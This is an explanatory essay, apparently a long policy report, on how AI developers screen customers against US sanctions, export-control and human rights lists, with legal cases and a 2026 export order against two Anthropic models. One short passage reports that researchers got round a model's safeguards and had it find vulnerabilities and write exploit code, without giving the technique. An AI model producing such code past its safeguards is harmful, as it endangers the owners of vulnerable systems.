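# Using government country and entity lists to decide who may access AI

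## The lists and how a company screens a customer against them

Companies that develop large AI models decide who may use them partly by comparing an applicant, its owners and its country with government lists, as banks and exporters do. Some lists name people and firms under sanctions. Others name buyers who need an export licence, or companies with ties to a foreign army. One long-running series of government reports describes human rights conditions country by country. In the United States, where the leading developers are based, the Treasury, the Commerce Department, the Pentagon and the State Department each keep at least one such source.

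None of these lists and reports was created with AI in mind. The Treasury uses its list to freeze property, Commerce uses its list to control shipments of goods and technology, and the State Department began its reports in the 1970s to inform Congress about governments that received American aid. People disagree about how much weight an AI developer should give them. Some would have a developer refuse only the customers the law requires it to refuse. Others would add blanket rules about countries and ownership, or would trust the developer's own knowledge of a customer above any list. Whichever view is right, the developer has to know what each list is and what a match on it means.

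### An applicant from Singapore

Bukit Lane Pte. Ltd., a hypothetical private limited company in Singapore, writes software that sorts and summarises documents. It asks an American developer for access to a model over the internet. It has eleven staff and two directors. A Hong Kong firm holds 30 percent of its shares, and its one large prospective client is the interior ministry of a nearby country. None of these details is damning, but the developer needs to check most of them.

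The developer begins with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what risk it poses. Banks use these checks against financial crime, and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes how an AI company could adapt them. The company would ask for an identity document or photograph, the customer's intended use of the model, and evidence that the customer handles risky capabilities responsibly. It would then draw up a risk profile, monitor the model's inputs and outputs for suspicious patterns, and report what it finds to law enforcement. Because the same capability can be used for defence or attack, the checks should let a genuine security firm find and fix holes in a bank's systems but deny that help to an unknown entity in North Korea. BlueDot Impact also notes drawbacks, including expense, delay and a loss of privacy for people who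 confide in a chatbot under a verified name.

The developer wants Bukit Lane's registration number, address, directors' passports and list of shareholders. These details can raise questions even before the developer searches any government list. *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance*, by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes warning signs that the Commerce Department wants exporters to look for in a new customer. They include being a reseller, having no website or entry in online business directories, and having an address similar to a listed party's. Bukit Lane is arguably a reseller, because it plans to sell the model's output inside its own product.

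### What each list is for

The source with the most legal force is the Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) List from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). According to OFAC's *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists*, it covers people and companies that belong to or act for targeted countries, as well as terrorists, drug traffickers and others designated under programmes that are not country-specific. Listing freezes a party's assets and generally bars US persons from dealing with it. OFAC also blocks some whole categories of people, including most Cuban nationals, whether or not they appear on the list.

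An exporter must get a licence, which the government may grant, before sending specified items to a party on Commerce's Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, says in its *Human Rights Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023) that the list covers parties involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, including human rights. Numerous Chinese government bodies and companies are listed, it says, for their part in abuses against the Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Because the licence requirement applies to goods, software and technology, a developer must also ask whether a customer who only sends questions to a model on the developer's own servers receives any such item. Commerce keeps several other lists of parties, and Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Avoid Export Diversion to Russia with Enhanced Screening* points out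 that each has its own requirements.

The Pentagon's Section 1260H list is named after a section of the defence authorisation act for 2021. Kobes, Townsend and colleagues explain in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026) that a company qualifies if it operates directly or indirectly in the United States and meets one of two further conditions. It must either have ties of ownership, control, affiliation or agency to certain Chinese military, security or other government bodies, or contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of drawing civilian firms into its defence industry. At first the list served only to "name and shame", in the words of WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). Congress has since added consequences, mostly by restricting what the Pentagon buys. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not contract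 with a listed company for goods, services or technology, and since January 2026 its contractors may not use a listed company's AI products in their Pentagon work without a waiver.

Those rules don't govern a developer's sales to a listed company, but a listing can still affect such sales through export law, which restricts transfers of certain items to military end users in China and some other countries. Kobes and colleagues explain that a 1260H listing does not prove that a company is a military end user, because the two definitions differ, but it is a red flag that obliges the supplier to investigate before transferring anything that export law covers. A company that is not on the list may still have military ties. WilmerHale reports that the Pentagon removed ten companies in June 2026 because it found that they did not operate in the United States.

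The Export Administration Regulations also sort countries into lettered groups. Group D contains countries that raise concerns about weapons proliferation or national security, and group E contains those under embargo or terrorism-related controls. Whether an exporter needs a licence can depend on both the item and the destination's group, so the regulations can permit the export of one item to a country and restrict another.

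The State Department's *Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* are the chief example of a human rights country report. Embassy officers write the first drafts and officials in Washington edit them. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025) notes that the reports do not rank or compare countries. It also notes that the department has never used them to announce which governments show "a consistent pattern of gross violations", the legal standard at which American law restricts aid. Software can check a customer's name against a list of names, but these reports are narratives with no score or cut-off, so somebody has to read them.

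| Source | Who maintains it | What puts a party or country in it | What follows in law | How often it changes | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List | Treasury (OFAC) | Acting for a targeted country, or designation for terrorism, drug trafficking and similar conduct | Frozen assets; US persons generally may not deal with the party | Often, on no set timetable | OFAC |
| Entity List | Commerce (Bureau of Industry and Security) | Activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests | A licence requirement for specified items | Whenever Commerce issues a rule adding or removing a party | Bureau of Industry and Security |
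| Section 1260H list | Pentagon | Operating in the US, with Chinese military or security ties or a role in military-civil fusion | Limits on Pentagon purchasing; a duty to investigate before supplying controlled items | Yearly by law; the last two editions date from January 2025 and June 2026 | Kobes and colleagues; WilmerHale |
| Country groups | Commerce | Proliferation, security, embargo or terrorism concerns about a country | Licence rules that vary with the item | When Commerce amends its regulations | Export Administration Regulations |
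| Country Reports | State Department | Nothing: they cover countries worldwide | No duty on a seller | Yearly; due by 25 February, though the edition on 2024 came out on 12 August 2025 | Congressional Research Service |

The entry on the SDN List's timetable comes from deverus' *OFAC SDN Overview*, a help page from a vendor of screening services.

A ban, a licence requirement, a procurement warning and a description of a country call for different responses, but screening software tends to present them all the same way. Commercial tools search several agencies' lists at once, along with lists created by the vendor or the user, and report every match as an alert. A developer that treats every alert as a ban will refuse a 1260H company it could lawfully serve, but if it responds to every alert only by asking more questions, it will eventually keep serving a blocked party while it waits for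 answers.

### Names, owners, country

Suppose the software flags one of Bukit Lane's directors because his name resembles an alias on the SDN List. OFAC's guidance, revised on 9 September 2026, sets out what to do next. The company first checks which list the alert refers to, since OFAC will not advise on another agency's list. It then compares the full entry with what it knows about the director's former names, nationality, passport number, date and place of birth, and address. A match on the surname alone, or a different date of birth, suggests that he is someone else. A shared address is weak evidence of a match, because many businesses can register at the same one. If the company can reasonably conclude that the match is false, it may go ahead.

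If several details agree and nothing rules the match out, the company looks for a licence or exemption that permits the dealing. If it finds none, it must freeze the property of a blocked person, or reject the transaction if the law forbids it but no blocked person has an interest in it. It must report either action to OFAC within ten business days.

OFAC used to tell companies with a close match to call a hotline. Its new guidance says that it does not confirm matches or false positives, and leaves companies to make "risk-based determinations." So even with the SDN List, the most mechanical of these sources, a company must judge for itself whether two records describe the same person.

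The developer next checks ownership. A company can be under sanctions without being on any list, because OFAC also blocks any entity that is at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by blocked persons. The developer therefore needs the shareholder registers of both Bukit Lane and its Hong Kong shareholder. If the second register leads to a large Chinese technology group on the Section 1260H list, no ban follows. The red flag under export law concerns supplying the listed group itself, and a minority stake in the applicant is even weaker evidence. But the stake is a good reason to ask whether the shareholder will have any access to the model.

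The country check is the easiest step when a customer has a single address. OFAC sanctions some entire jurisdictions, such as Iran, and a company must turn away business there even when no listed person is involved. Singapore is not one of these jurisdictions, but Bukit Lane is connected to three places: the country where it is incorporated, the territory its shareholder operates from, and the country whose ministry will use the product. A developer that checks only the billing address will miss the last two.

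### Intended use and the human rights reports

When asked about its client, Bukit Lane says that the interior ministry wants to sort and summarise large volumes of online posts. The ministry is on no list. The Country Reports become relevant here through guidance that the State Department issued on 30 September 2020 for American businesses selling surveillance-capable products to foreign governments. The department describes the guidance as voluntary in its text in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US State Department issues guidance on implementing UN Guiding Principles* (2020). The guidance applies the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which ask a company to carry out human rights due diligence, meaning its own continuing assessment of the harm its products may do to people's rights.

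According to Ropes & Gray's *US State Department Issues Human Rights Compliance Guidance for Exporters of Surveillance* (2020), the department's guidance covers any product that a buyer can use to monitor, collect or exploit sensitive data or communications, whatever the maker intended. Data analytics is one of the examples. The department wrote the guidance two years before ChatGPT, but a model that reads and sorts people's posts for an interior ministry easily fits the definition. The buyer may be a foreign government or a private firm with a close relationship to one, so a developer cannot ignore the guidance just because its contract is with a private firm such as Bukit Lane.

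The most important of the eight groups of recommendations for screening is the one on the end user's record. The seller should review credible reports about the government agency that will receive the product, "including the State Department's annual Country Reports on Human Rights Practices", along with news coverage and information from non-governmental and local sources. The review should focus on the particular agency where appropriate. If the customer is a ministry, a developer that reads only the chapter on its country has done less than the guidance recommends. The developer should also check whether the ministry has targeted journalists or minorities, how close it is to the security services, and whether it has misused similar tools before. The Country Reports may not be much help with a surveillance question, since the edition on 2024 has no dedicated discussion of privacy rights.

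The guidance also lists red flags, such as laws that unduly restrict civic space, the absence of independent courts, and a record so poor that misuse is a credible worry. Ropes & Gray stress that a red flag alone does not mean the seller should end a transaction, and that its weight depends on context. If a business relationship links the seller to harm, the seller should consider how much leverage it has, how severe the abuse is, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people's rights. The guidance gives companies questions to ask rather than a list of forbidden countries, so two careful companies could reach different decisions about the same ministry.

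Some of the recommended safeguards suit a hosted AI model better than most surveillance equipment. The department prefers cloud-based access to installation on the buyer's premises because the seller can cut off cloud access. It suggests contract terms that limit how the customer may use the product, and it recommends disabling the product after a credible and significant complaint until an investigation is complete. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can do nearly all of this, provided it notices the misuse, while a company that has shipped interception hardware can do little of it.

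Since October 2020, the Commerce Department has weighed human rights in almost all applications to export items on its control list. Its Bureau of Industry and Security refers exporters who need to assess a customer to the same Country Reports and State Department guidance. The bureau also warns that an exporter may not "self-blind" by ignoring information that reaches it in the ordinary course of business. So once Bukit Lane has named the ministry, a developer could not leave the ministry out of a licence application.

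### The decision, and the next one

Bukit Lane's flagged director has a different date of birth from the man on the SDN List, and no blocked person owns half the company. However, one shareholder has a parent company on the Section 1260H list, and the ministry that is the end client may have a poor record. Unless export law covers what the developer is supplying, it is free on these findings to accept or refuse Bukit Lane. It could admit the company for ordinary work and exclude the ministry's project by contract, or ask for more information about the shareholder and the ministry before deciding.

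A company will have to revisit its decision about a customer, because OFAC can add a name on any working day and customers take on new owners, clients and projects. The State Department's guidance advises sellers to repeat their due diligence before renewing a licence, when the customer starts new activities, and when politics in the customer's country shifts. Commerce also alerts companies and universities to risky parties that are not on its public lists, and *BIS Issues Guidance on Addressing Export Diversion Risks* (2024), from its Bureau of Industry and Security, announced guidance on the ways it does this.

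### Two ways to be wrong

A screening decision can be wrong in two ways. A **false clearance** admits a customer who goes on to cause the harm the check was meant to prevent, and a **false refusal** turns away a customer who would not have caused it. Name matching produces both errors.

Allen and Hatfield (2025), in *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, took names from OFAC's lists and paired each with a variant that should match and a lookalike that should not. One listed name is "Mellat Insurance Company". The variant that should match is "Mellat Ins. Co."; the lookalike is "Mellot Insurance Corp.", a different firm. Much screening software relies on "fuzzy" matching, which scores how similar two strings of text are. A standard measure, the Levenshtein distance, counts the single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions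 that turn one string into the other:

- "Mellat Insurance Company" to "Mellat Ins. Co.": 11 edits
- "Mellat Insurance Company" to "Mellot Insurance Corp.": 5 edits

The innocent firm's name is closer to the listed name than the sanctioned insurer's own variant is. Dividing the number of edits by the length of the longer name, 24 characters, and subtracting the result from one gives a similarity of about 54 out of 100 for the true variant and about 79 for the lookalike. No alert threshold can therefore stop the insurer and clear the innocent firm. A threshold of 70 clears the insurer and stops the innocent firm, 50 stops both, and 90 clears both. Expanding the abbreviations before comparing the names fixes this case, but only if someone has anticipated the problem.

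On 24 February 2015, OFAC put a Slovenian software company, SIS d.o.o., and its majority owner on the SDN List as narcotics traffickers. According to OFAC's *Enforcement Information for November 25, 2019* (2019), Apple screened its app developers against the new names that same day, but its tool failed to match "SIS DOO" in Apple's records with "SIS d.o.o." on the list ("d.o.o." is the Slovenian suffix for a limited company). The address in Apple's records matched the published one. The records also included the owner's full name, but he was listed as an account administrator, and Apple screened only people listed as developers. Apple went on hosting and selling the company's apps for about two years, made 47 payments connected with them, and settled with OFAC for $466,912. Failing to check the owner and the address seems worse than missing the spelling variant, since either check would have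 caught the company however its name was spelled.

Screening can also make the opposite mistake and flag someone who is not on the list. In 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car on credit in Dublin, California, and the dealer wrongly told him that he was on the government's "terrorist list". The credit bureau TransUnion had attached an alert to his file because his name resembled one on OFAC's list. *Supreme Court Observations on Transunion v. Ramirez*, by Cruz-Alvarez and Stamps Todd, explains that TransUnion had compared only first and last names. OFAC recommends comparing birth dates too, but TransUnion did not. The lawsuit that followed covered 8,185 people with such alerts in their files, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). The Court ruled that some of them had no right to sue.

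Better software helps with both errors. In Allen and Hatfield's test, fuzzy methods barely worked on the hard cases, giving true variants and lookalikes roughly the same average score. Compared with the best fuzzy method, large language models cut false positives by 92 percent and raised the detection rate by 11 percent. They were more than ten thousand times slower, so Allen and Hatfield propose sending them only the uncertain cases, which cut the running time by 45 percent with no loss of accuracy. Speed matters less to a developer reviewing a new business customer than to a bank clearing payments every second.

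The test was easier than real screening, though. It used company names and street addresses from ten countries, all in Europe, North America or Australasia, and it left out the names of individuals because OFAC's lists contain so many phonetic transliterations of them. A developer checking the directors of a firm in Singapore or Hong Kong will constantly have to deal with transliterated names.

Even perfect matching software can only establish whether a customer is on the list, not whether it would misuse the model. Refusing a listed company that would only have used the model for harmless work, such as translating invoices, is a false refusal, even if the law requires it. If the interior ministry uses Bukit Lane's product to find and arrest its critics, admitting Bukit Lane was a false clearance, even though every name check was correct.

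## The case for following government lists and going no further

A developer that took the narrowest view of its job would probably accept Bukit Lane as a customer, despite the ministry project. No blocked person owns half the company, the ministry is on no list, and the State Department's advice about surveillance products is voluntary. On this view, a developer refuses the people sanctions law requires it to refuse, applies for a licence where export law requires one, and investigates the red flags that the law obliges it to investigate. It gives everyone else an account and leaves governments to decide whether a foreign interior ministry should have better software.

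That can be an excuse for doing as little as possible. But there is a serious argument behind it, about who has the right to shut people out of a technology. It makes five claims:

1. Governments hold intelligence that companies lack. An agency may know from intercepted messages that a small trading firm buys for a missile programme, while a developer sees a website and a scanned passport.
2. Officials answer to courts and voters. Nobody elected an AI company's compliance team.
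3. A public list treats customers and competitors alike. Every American developer has to apply the same list, so a listed party can't simply take its business from a strict one to a lax one.
4. A listed party can petition for removal.
5. A company that improvises does none of this. It can refuse a customer on a hunch, give no reason and hear no appeal.

If all five are true, a developer that turns away an unlisted customer is replacing the government's decision with its own, which is less informed and less accountable.

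Some of these arguments are weak even in principle. The directors of a Singaporean firm can't vote in American elections, so an official's accountability to voters gives them little protection. The last claim also assumes a careless company, when a developer could publish its criteria, explain its refusals and let an outside panel hear appeals. But a developer could not give itself an intelligence service, bind its competitors or create a court with the power to overrule it, so the argument depends mostly on whether governments actually provide those things.

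### Getting on and off the Entity List

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes the procedure for its Entity List in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. An End-User Review Committee decides all additions, changes and removals. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes the departments of State, Defense and Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member agency can propose a name, and the committee votes within 30 days of receiving the proposal unless all the members agree to wait.

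The committee needs reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that a party has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, is doing so now, or poses a significant risk of doing so. BIS restated that standard in September 2025. This standard is much lower than the standard of proof at a trial, and it covers parties that have not yet done anything.

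A majority vote can add a name to the list, but removing one requires a unanimous vote. When the Treasury sits out, four agencies vote, so three of them can add a company, and any one can block its removal unless another agency takes the matter to a more senior committee. From there it can go to a review board and finally to the President.

Such caution makes more sense for goods, which nobody can recall, than for a hosted AI model.

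BIS (2008) added the right to request removal to the regulations in August 2008. A listed party sends the committee's chair a written request with supporting information, and the agencies vote under the same 30-day timetable. The reply must state the decision and that it is final. The procedure does not require the committee to give reasons, and the party can't appeal to anyone else in the department. Some requests succeed. For example, one BIS rule removed a single person because the committee had approved that person's request. The committee must also review the list regularly to check whether the grounds for each entry still apply.

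Listed parties get more process than most companies offer a rejected customer, but less than the argument suggests. Moloney (2025), in a law review comment, describes listings as often opaque and slow, with limited review by courts. The proposed reforms include giving listed parties a justification based on facts, citing the specific legal provision behind each listing, and setting a more accurate timetable for removals. Moloney supports the list and wants to protect the government's authority to keep it.

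### Two listed companies go to court

On 14 January 2021 the Pentagon named Xiaomi, the Chinese smartphone maker, a "Communist Chinese military company" under a law that predates Section 1260H. The label barred Americans from owning Xiaomi's shares. The Pentagon gave no explanation until Xiaomi sued, and then it produced a two-page memo.

The memo cited Xiaomi's investment in 5G and AI, which have military uses, and a Chinese ministry's award to its chief executive as an "Outstanding Builder of Socialism with Chinese Characteristics". In *Xiaomi Corporation v. Department of Defense* (2021), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found neither persuasive. Xiaomi's competitors were also putting 5G and AI into their phones, and more than 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award since 2004, including the leaders of an infant formula company and a chilli sauce brand. The memo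 also misquoted the statute it relied on. The court blocked the designation on 12 March, eight weeks after the listing, and *US Government Agrees to Remove Xiaomi from Communist Chinese Military Company List* (2021) reports that the Pentagon agreed on 11 May to remove the company from the list.

This supports the argument from legitimacy where it relies on courts but weakens it where it relies on government intelligence. Both facts came from Xiaomi's annual report, which any developer could have downloaded, and the government's lawyer said the government did not plan to rely on anything else. An agency may well hold secret evidence about a company it lists, but a listing alone doesn't show that it does.

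The Xiaomi case also supports going no further than a list requires. By mid-February the company had lost about $10 billion in market value. A European customer pulled out of a planned partnership, and two other large customers said they would have to focus on other brands. The designation restricted investment, not trade, so a company could have complied fully and kept doing business with Xiaomi. Those that left were reacting to the label, which turned out to have almost no basis.

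Xiaomi could win because the Pentagon's list was subject to the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law under which American courts review agency actions. Congress has largely excluded Entity List decisions from that act. In July 2020 Commerce listed Changji Esquel, which runs a cotton-spinning mill in Xinjiang, for using the forced labour of Muslim minorities, which the company denies. The company tested what court review remains by suing, arguing among other things that Commerce had given no specific and articulable facts to support the listing.

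In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, the appeals court declined to review the agency's reasons for the listing. Judge Katsas (2022) explained that a listed party can still ask a court to find that the agency plainly exceeded its powers, but such claims have an "extremely limited scope", and a judge hearing one cannot weigh the evidence or decide whether the agency's explanation was good enough. An earlier decision had called a claim of this kind "essentially a Hail Mary pass", and Katsas applied the phrase to Changji Esquel's. The company had also raised a constitutional due-process claim, which was not before the appeals court.

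Commerce may have had excellent evidence for listing the mill, but no court tested it. Petitioning for removal had not helped either. The company's parent said that the government could not give "any concrete timeline" for removal, according to the trade publication Just Style. The mill was still on the list two years after it was added.

In February and March 2026 the administration designated Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, a supply-chain risk to national security and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. The designation targeted a supplier rather than a customer, but it raised the same question about evidence. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim". Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal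 and baseless'* (2026) notes that a narrower case about a different rule was still pending in Washington in late August.

Officials answer to courts for some designations, but barely for the Entity List. The two successful challenges show that an agency sometimes lists a company on evidence that a careful compliance department would not accept, though they don't show that most challengers win.

### Check everyone, refuse only the listed

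Much of the thinking about KYC in AI goes back to a proposal about cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese firms could still use the same chips over the internet. A bill introduced in July 2023 would have banned cloud providers from supporting remote use of these chips by anyone in China or Macau.

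Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, opposed a blanket ban. They expected that a ban would make American firms lose market share while Chinese customers built their own capacity or rented it elsewhere. They also thought a ban was unnecessary because a provider can see how much computing power each customer uses and cut a customer off at any time, whereas no one can control a chip after it leaves the country.

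Microsoft had already called for KYC in AI, and Egan and Heim worked out how it might operate. The checks would apply only to customers using very large amounts of computing power, initially about as much as it took to train GPT-4 or Claude 2. On top of the usual KYC checks, the provider would compare the customer with a "high-risk" profile set by the government. The profile might include appearing on the SDN List or Entity List, having a board with significant ties to a country of concern, using internet addresses there, or receiving funding from an unclear source.

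A match with the profile would mainly lead the provider to report to the government, which would decide whether a new restriction was needed. Egan and Heim also proposed changing the export rules so that a company on the Entity List could not rent computing power above the threshold without a licence. They say in a footnote that they do not propose extending export controls to anyone beyond that list. Under their scheme, the provider would still learn about its customers, but most refusals would not depend on its judgment. This makes the scheme a better version of the list-only position than one in which the provider checks names and ignores everything else.

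This argument applies less well to a company that sells access to a finished model. Egan and Heim were writing about training and left the everyday running of models outside their scope. The cloud provider they describe would know how many chips a customer used and for how long, but would not need to see the customer's data or code, and some providers make it technically impossible for themselves to look. Leaving the judgment to the government is easier to defend for a supplier that sees so little than for a developer that hosts its own model, which can often see what customers ask and what the model answers.

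The government took up part of the idea on 29 January 2024, when Commerce proposed a new rule. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, it would have imposed KYC, monitoring and reporting duties on American cloud providers and their foreign resellers. Providers would have had to identify their foreign customers, and additional provisions covered the training of large AI models that could assist cyberattacks. The rule was based partly on a January 2021 order about foreign hackers, so AI was a late addition. The comment period closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an AI policy database entry based on a March 2025 copy, describes the rule as proposed but not enacted, and no final version appears to have followed.

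A developer can't tell whether a customer is on a list without knowing who the customer is. The rule that would have told cloud providers how to identify their customers never took effect, so even a developer that wants only to follow the lists has to design its own identity checks.

The Entity List also may not cover hosted models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. Users of a hosted model receive its answers but not its source code or its weights, the numbers that make it work. If that reasoning is right, a developer could let a listed company use its chatbot without a licence, and a developer that refused would be going further than the list. A defender of the list-only view can't easily object to serving that company. The list gets its authority from an official procedure, and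 officials following that procedure required a licence for specified items but did not decide that the company should have no American services. Anyone who finds it absurd to serve the company would have to rely on new regulations, as Egan and Heim suggested, or on the developer's own reasons for refusing.

### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 Commerce took the opposite view of hosted access. On 9 June Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners working on cyber defence.

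Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, says the letter barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. The letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

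The letter named no customers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, it covered everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as entities incorporated elsewhere. It therefore applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Chinese intelligence officer. It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes. The regulation the letter cited concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, so it is hard to explain why the letter extended it to all foreigners.

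Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The company could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

A report from Amazon researchers who had got round Fable's safeguards triggered the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and says they could do the same. This account comes from the company with the most to lose. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said that Anthropic's handling of the problem had destroyed trust. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that the order rested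 on the government's own evaluation of the risk, which it has not published.

Commerce lifted the controls in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed what he called "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos again (Reddie 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). On 30 June, after 18 days, Commerce lifted the restrictions altogether. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and faster warning of misuse.

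No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. If the case had continued, it would probably have faced the same limits on judicial review as Changji Esquel, because the order relied on the same export-control statute.

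### Does deference to lists extend to such an order?

The letter was legally binding until someone withdrew it or a court set it aside, so a developer whose whole policy is to follow the law had to comply. Anthropic complied while publicly disagreeing.

Under the argument from legitimacy, however, a developer should not only comply with the government's decisions about whom to exclude but also treat them as better than its own. The reasons for trusting a list in this way mostly don't apply to this letter. No committee of agencies voted on it, and Kessler confirmed at a July hearing that there was no interagency review and said that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The letter also treated competitors unequally, binding one company while, by Anthropic's account, rival models with the same abilities stayed on sale. There was no published test for getting the restriction lifted, so four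 House members from both parties asked for one in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They also asked what evidence the department had and whether it had judged other models by the same standard.

The claim about intelligence still holds up. The government may have known something that it could not put in a letter, and a committee with 30 days to vote is poorly suited to handling a danger discovered that week. Those are good reasons to obey first and argue later, but weaker reasons to believe that foreigners in general are unsafe customers, which nobody in the administration seems to have argued.

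The letter differs from a list, but it still affects the case for following lists. Letters that privately tell one company it needs a licence are an established part of export control, and the Entity List's own procedure lets the committee choose such a letter instead of a public entry. Commerce has sent them to Nvidia about sales to China. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the July hearing that private letters were increasingly replacing transparent rules, at a time when BIS had added nobody to the Entity List since the previous October. If that continues, following the government's lists will increasingly mean following instructions that have few of the qualities that made the lists worth following.

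A developer can obey a government order without adopting the government's view of who is dangerous, and the difference shows once the order ends. A developer that had taken the June letter as evidence about who is dangerous would have kept treating foreign customers more strictly in July. Anthropic instead reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. HSF Kramer report that it had meanwhile changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect customers' citizenship and nationality, which might let it obey another such order without also cutting off Americans.

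## The case for adding country and ownership rules

When Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide in July 2026, it still refused many customers who weren't on any American list. For example, it won't give an account to a games studio in Singapore with a Chinese majority owner, even if the studio is under no sanctions and needs no export licence. Anthropic made this ownership rule itself in September 2025, and it is the leading example of a developer going further than the lists require.

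Anthropic already had a country rule, which refuses customers based on where they are located or headquartered. In 2025 it added an ownership rule, which extends restrictions to companies in which restricted parties own more than a set share. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says that companies from places it did not serve had kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

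### What Anthropic prohibits, and why

Anthropic's rule bars any organisation, wherever it operates, whose ownership structure subjects it to control from a place where Anthropic does not permit its products. Anthropic says this "includes" entities more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such places, so a company below that threshold can still be barred.

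The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that the ban also covers organisations that use Claude through a cloud provider, and that no major American AI company had done this before. The restriction is part of the customer's contract because Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* incorporate its policy on supported regions. It is separate from Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), which concerns how people use the models, so a Chinese-owned game studio is barred even if it promises to use Claude only to write dialogue.

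According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), by November 2026 the policy barred three groups: people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there and their employees abroad, and companies in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake. Russian media reported that month that the clause on employees was new, but Meduza found the May and November versions of the policy identical.

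Anthropic gives three reasons for the ownership rule. First, a company under Chinese control may be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. Second, a subsidiary could build applications that end up serving an adversary's armed forces. Third, **distillation**, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another, could help a Chinese laboratory catch up.

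Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive told the Financial Times the rule would cost the company revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". A loss of that size suggests the rule is more than a gesture. But the third reason is partly commercial, because Anthropic's announcement also raises the concern that these companies will compete with American and allied ones. Businesses normally want to keep rivals from copying their products, but that aim needs a different defence from keeping a model away from an army.

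### What OpenAI and Google check instead

OpenAI and Google have country rules without a published ownership rule. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that it may suspend accounts that people use from an unsupported country, and that it will block customers who pay with a method from one. It does not mention owners. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* likewise allow access only from an available region. (An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model.)

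Each company draws up its own list of places where its API is available. Afghanistan is on OpenAI's list but not on Google's list for the Gemini API. Hong Kong isn't on Google's list either, but Google directs customers in unlisted places to try the same API through Vertex AI, its cloud platform.

Singapore is on Google's list, and OpenAI serves it too. In July 2026, it became public that both developers supplied AI services to the Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* (2026), drawing on a Financial Times investigation, reports that both developers confirmed this. The sales were legal, but all three parent companies are on the Section 1260H list.

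OpenAI defended the practice, telling the newspaper, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access". It said that it serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. Google pointed to its ban on distillation and conceded that geography alone does little to stop a determined user.

### From the state to the parent to the subsidiary

The argument for an ownership rule is that a government can give an order to a parent company, and the parent can pass it to a subsidiary that looks like an ordinary customer to the developer. The developer can't see the order but can usually find out who owns the customer, so it should check ownership.

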